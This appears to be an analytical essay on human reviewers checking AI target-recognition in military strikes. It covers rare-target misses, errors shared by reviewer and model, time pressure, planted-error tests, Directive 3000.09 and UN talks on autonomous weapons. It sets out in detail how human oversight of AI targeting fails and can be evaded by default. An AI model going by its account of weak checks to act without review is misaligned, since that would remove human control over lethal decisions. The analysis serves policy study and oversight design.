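People often overlook things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that rarity made people demand more evidence before they said a tool was there, but didn't make them less able to see it.

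Some of these misses may be slips made out of habit. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, the effect disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder pictures, closer to real luggage, people who could correct their answers still missed many rare targets.

The mistake a target reviewer is likely to make depends on whether wrong flags or right ones are rare. If 98 per cent of the flags are right, only one in 50 is wrong, and the reviewer may get used to approving them. In the broad search only 18 per cent are right, so the reviewer could get used to rejecting flags and start to reject real tanks. This is an extrapolation, since the volunteers were looking for objects and not checking labels, but it fits the finding that people catch fewer failures of a consistently reliable machine.

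### Why the reviewer and the model make the same mistakes

A person and a model can make the same mistakes without influencing each other, because a bad image is hard for both. Suppose each, working alone, mistakes 2 per cent of the 9,950 other vehicles for tanks. If their errors were unrelated, the person would approve 2 per cent of the model's 199 wrong flags, or about four.

Now suppose that 300 of those vehicles appear in poor images, blurred or half under trees, and that the person and the model each get half of these wrong. Each makes 150 mistakes on the poor images and 49 on the rest, so the overall error rate is still 2 per cent. But they get about 75 of the same vehicles wrong, so the person approves about 75 wrong flags instead of four. If the person also keeps 95 per cent of the real tanks, nearly two-thirds of the approved targets are wrong.

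A test that shows reviewers a random set of vehicles would therefore greatly exaggerate how well they catch the model's errors. An accurate test would have to use images that the model got wrong. Adding another reviewer would not solve the problem either, because the second person would see the same blurred outline.

These figures leave out automation bias. A reviewer who sees the word "tank" before forming an opinion will probably share more of the machine's errors.

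### Time, other information and freedom to refuse

War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, the widely cited pace of the Iran war, leaves about 86 seconds per targeting decision. That is the time available if one team made every decision in turn. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes for each, and planners had probably picked many of the targets before the war began. The figure does not measure how long reviewers spent on each target, but it is a good reason to ask how many reviewers there were.

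Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who can only look at the same few pixels. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov was the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. He had information that the computer lacked. By his later account, he doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any.

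A reviewer may not know whether a piece of information comes from a source other than the machine. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. If three offices send reports based on the same detection, the reviewer still has only one source.

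There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers feel free to refuse. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, which should make refusing safer for a reviewer's career. A command that measures success in targets struck per day creates the opposite incentive.

Policy can also set an acceptable level of error before the reviewer sees any target. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If so, an officer who considered that level too low would have had to challenge the policy, which is much harder than rejecting one target.

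### Targets that nobody reviews

The model in the example failed to flag five tanks, and a reviewer cannot find them by checking its 244 flags, however carefully. War on the Rocks describes a broader version of this problem, a "triage trap" in which software determines which options a commander sees.

Searching the unflagged vehicles by hand would be slow, and reviewers would probably miss a larger share of targets in this task than in any other because the targets are so rare. Five tanks among 9,756 vehicles is about one in 2,000, far rarer than the tools in the luggage pictures. A random spot check of 500 unflagged vehicles would have a 77 per cent chance of including none of the missed tanks, and the analyst might then conclude that the model had found everything. A unit could learn more by parking some of its own vehicles in similar terrain and counting how many the model finds.

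### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. The earlier experiments suggest that this can reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, but it takes time.

The gain in accuracy may also be small. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared whole ways of dividing work between people and an AI. Their online participants judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with a probability x from the language model GPT-4o that the statement was true. Let V(x) be the share of cases that people get right after seeing x. If the AI's probabilities are calibrated, simply following its answer is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Handing the case to a person therefore improves accuracy only when

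V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

When the AI was confident, people who saw its answer did worse than the AI alone, mainly because they overrated their own evidence. They also put in less effort, though this did little damage. When the AI was uncertain, people did better than it did, but seeing its probability hardly helped them. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's probability for those remaining cases made no measurable difference. The researchers estimated that combining people's own judgements with the AI's would have added almost nothing.

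This arrangement would be dangerous for targeting because letting the AI decide the confident cases would mean strikes without human review. The rule relies on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy. The US Air Force's missile-recognition program reported high confidence but was mostly wrong, so the rule would have exempted many of its errors from human checking. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad.

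People did nearly as well when they judged uncertain cases without the AI's answer. This result is more useful to armed forces, because a unit could send doubtful images to an analyst unlabelled and get a more independent opinion, though the analysis would take longer. If people must decide every case, however, withholding the AI's answer throughout is a poor idea. Participants who decided every case were significantly more accurate when they saw the AI's probability, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact number.

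The value of human judgement could also shrink as models improve. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, replaced GPT-4o, the best mixture of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. That estimate is for fact-checking, where no opponent is disguising targets, but it is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer always improves accuracy.

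Units can also hide low-confidence detections. Suppose a higher threshold removes 99 of the 199 wrong flags and five of the 45 right ones. The reviewer who keeps 95 per cent of right flags and 10 per cent of wrong ones then approves 38 tanks and 10 other vehicles. The share of approved flags that are wrong falls from 32 to 21 per cent, but the unit misses five more tanks. The improvement is probably smaller in practice, because the wrong flags that remain tend to be the ones that look most like tanks.

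A second source of information could remove more errors. If another sensor confirms 90 per cent of the real tanks and 10 per cent of the wrong flags that the reviewer has approved, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's, the approved list shrinks to about 38 tanks and 2 other vehicles, an error rate of 5 per cent. The extra check loses four or five real tanks, requires another flight or satellite pass, and adds delay. The calculation does not hold if the second source repeats the first, as when two target lists copy the same outdated record, or if a decoy fools both sensors.

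Airport security offers a model for keeping reviewers alert. Software inserts images of fictitious weapons into luggage X-rays and then tells screeners whether they caught them. The 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues supports a version of this method. Short bursts of practice with feedback, in which targets were common, helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Several other attempts to counter the effect of rarity failed.

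Planted errors would also give a unit an estimate of how often its reviewers pass false detections, which it otherwise lacks. If a reviewer passes 20 out of 100 planted false detections, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 13 and 29 per cent. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as the model's real ones, or the test will underestimate how often reviewers pass real errors. Planted errors also take up working time and may lead reviewers to reject more real targets, and the software has to guarantee that a planted target never reaches a firing unit.

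Training is cheaper, but the experiments with students and cadets support it only modestly. Kahn and colleagues (2024) recommend qualification standards so that users understand what a system can and can't do. The Tesla case in the same study suggests that warnings alone may not help much. In 2016, the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot was watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 to add more prominent alerts and other controls, and within months the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation into whether the update worked.

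If reviewers must spend two minutes on each flag instead of 20 seconds, checking 244 flags takes just over eight hours instead of 81 minutes. A commander can employ six times as many reviewers, give them fewer flags, or accept the delay, which may let a mobile launcher escape or fire. No published experiment shows how many seconds a reviewer needs to catch a given share of wrong target labels, so any minimum time would be a guess until a force tested its own analysts.

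War on the Rocks proposes a second AI system that continuously challenges each recommended target on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, but concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. Such a system could be good at finding an old database entry or a school listed in a business directory. It would be much less useful for identifying a blurred vehicle if it had been trained on the same images as the model it was checking.

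### What the rules require

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Weapons must also be robust enough to minimise failures that could cause unintended engagements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. An annotated copy from the think tank CNAS (2023) shows that the directive also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a human operator has selected.

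The directive does not specify how long the operator must look, what else the operator must consult, or how many selections may be wrong. An operator who accepts a model's suggestion after a few seconds has still selected the target. It is also debatable how far the directive covers software like Maven, which proposes targets but is not itself a weapon. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, but no new text appears to be public yet.

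The Pentagon's separate doctrine on choosing targets changed in April 2026. Bloomberg, which saw the unpublished document, reports that it describes humans initiating actions in current practice and AI initiating them in future systems while humans monitor. An inattentive reviewer's typical mistake would then shift from approving a bad target to failing to stop a strike that proceeds by default, and people are poor at noticing problems without an alert. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't supply them.

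Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the legally non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on military AI by October 2024. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use such systems or approve their use, so that they understand the systems' limits and are less prone to automation bias. Training is one of the weaker remedies for this bias, and the declaration has no provision for checking whether it worked.

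International humanitarian law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that this duty applies to the particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. Sari (2026) divides the duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object legally and establishing that this individual object is the one in question. A reviewer who doesn't know the model's precision in the area can't properly assess the reliability of its labels.

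UN talks on autonomous weapons have come closest to naming the problems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", realistic simulations, and measures to reduce automation bias and bias in data sets "as much as possible". It set no standard for judging whether those measures had worked.

The experts adopted their final report in September 2026. It still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. According to a UN transcript, one delegation had asked during the talks for tests that reflect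 the unpredictability of real combat. In November the treaty's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A recognition model with a human reviewer may fall outside any such instrument. The September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this definition depends on what a system can do, so sensors and software that could feed an autonomous weapon might count as parts of one. Software that only advises a person is harder to fit within the definition. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommends that states consider separate talks on AI decision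 support.

None of this requires a force to measure how often its reviewers and models are both wrong about the same target. To do so, it would need to record, for each kind of terrain, the share of approved targets that later prove wrong, the share of planted errors that reviewers approve, and the time reviewers spend on each decision.

### Whether faster targeting protects civilians

Humans also kill civilians when they choose targets without AI. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul watched a white car for hours, decided that its driver was a terrorist and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A review blamed confirmation bias among other failings. Software that noticed a child entering the frame, or compared the target with newer images, might have prevented the strike. Faster targeting can also protect people if it lets a force hit a launcher on an open road before the crew parks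 it between houses or fires on a town.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that autonomous weapons have real advantages in processing data, deciding quickly and working without a radio link. It argues, however, that these advantages arise in the conditions where AI models are most fragile, automation bias is strongest and no human can step in. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost contact with its operator, but less so for analysts at a headquarters, who can often wait for another image.

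However, commanders may not let reviewers wait. Suppose a force hits 100 targets a day and four are wrong. If AI halves the error rate but lets the force hit 300 targets a day, six are wrong. The war might end sooner, which could still lower the total number of wrong strikes, but nobody can assume that in advance. A commander who wanted the software to protect civilians could keep the number of strikes the same and use the time saved to get a recent picture of every target.
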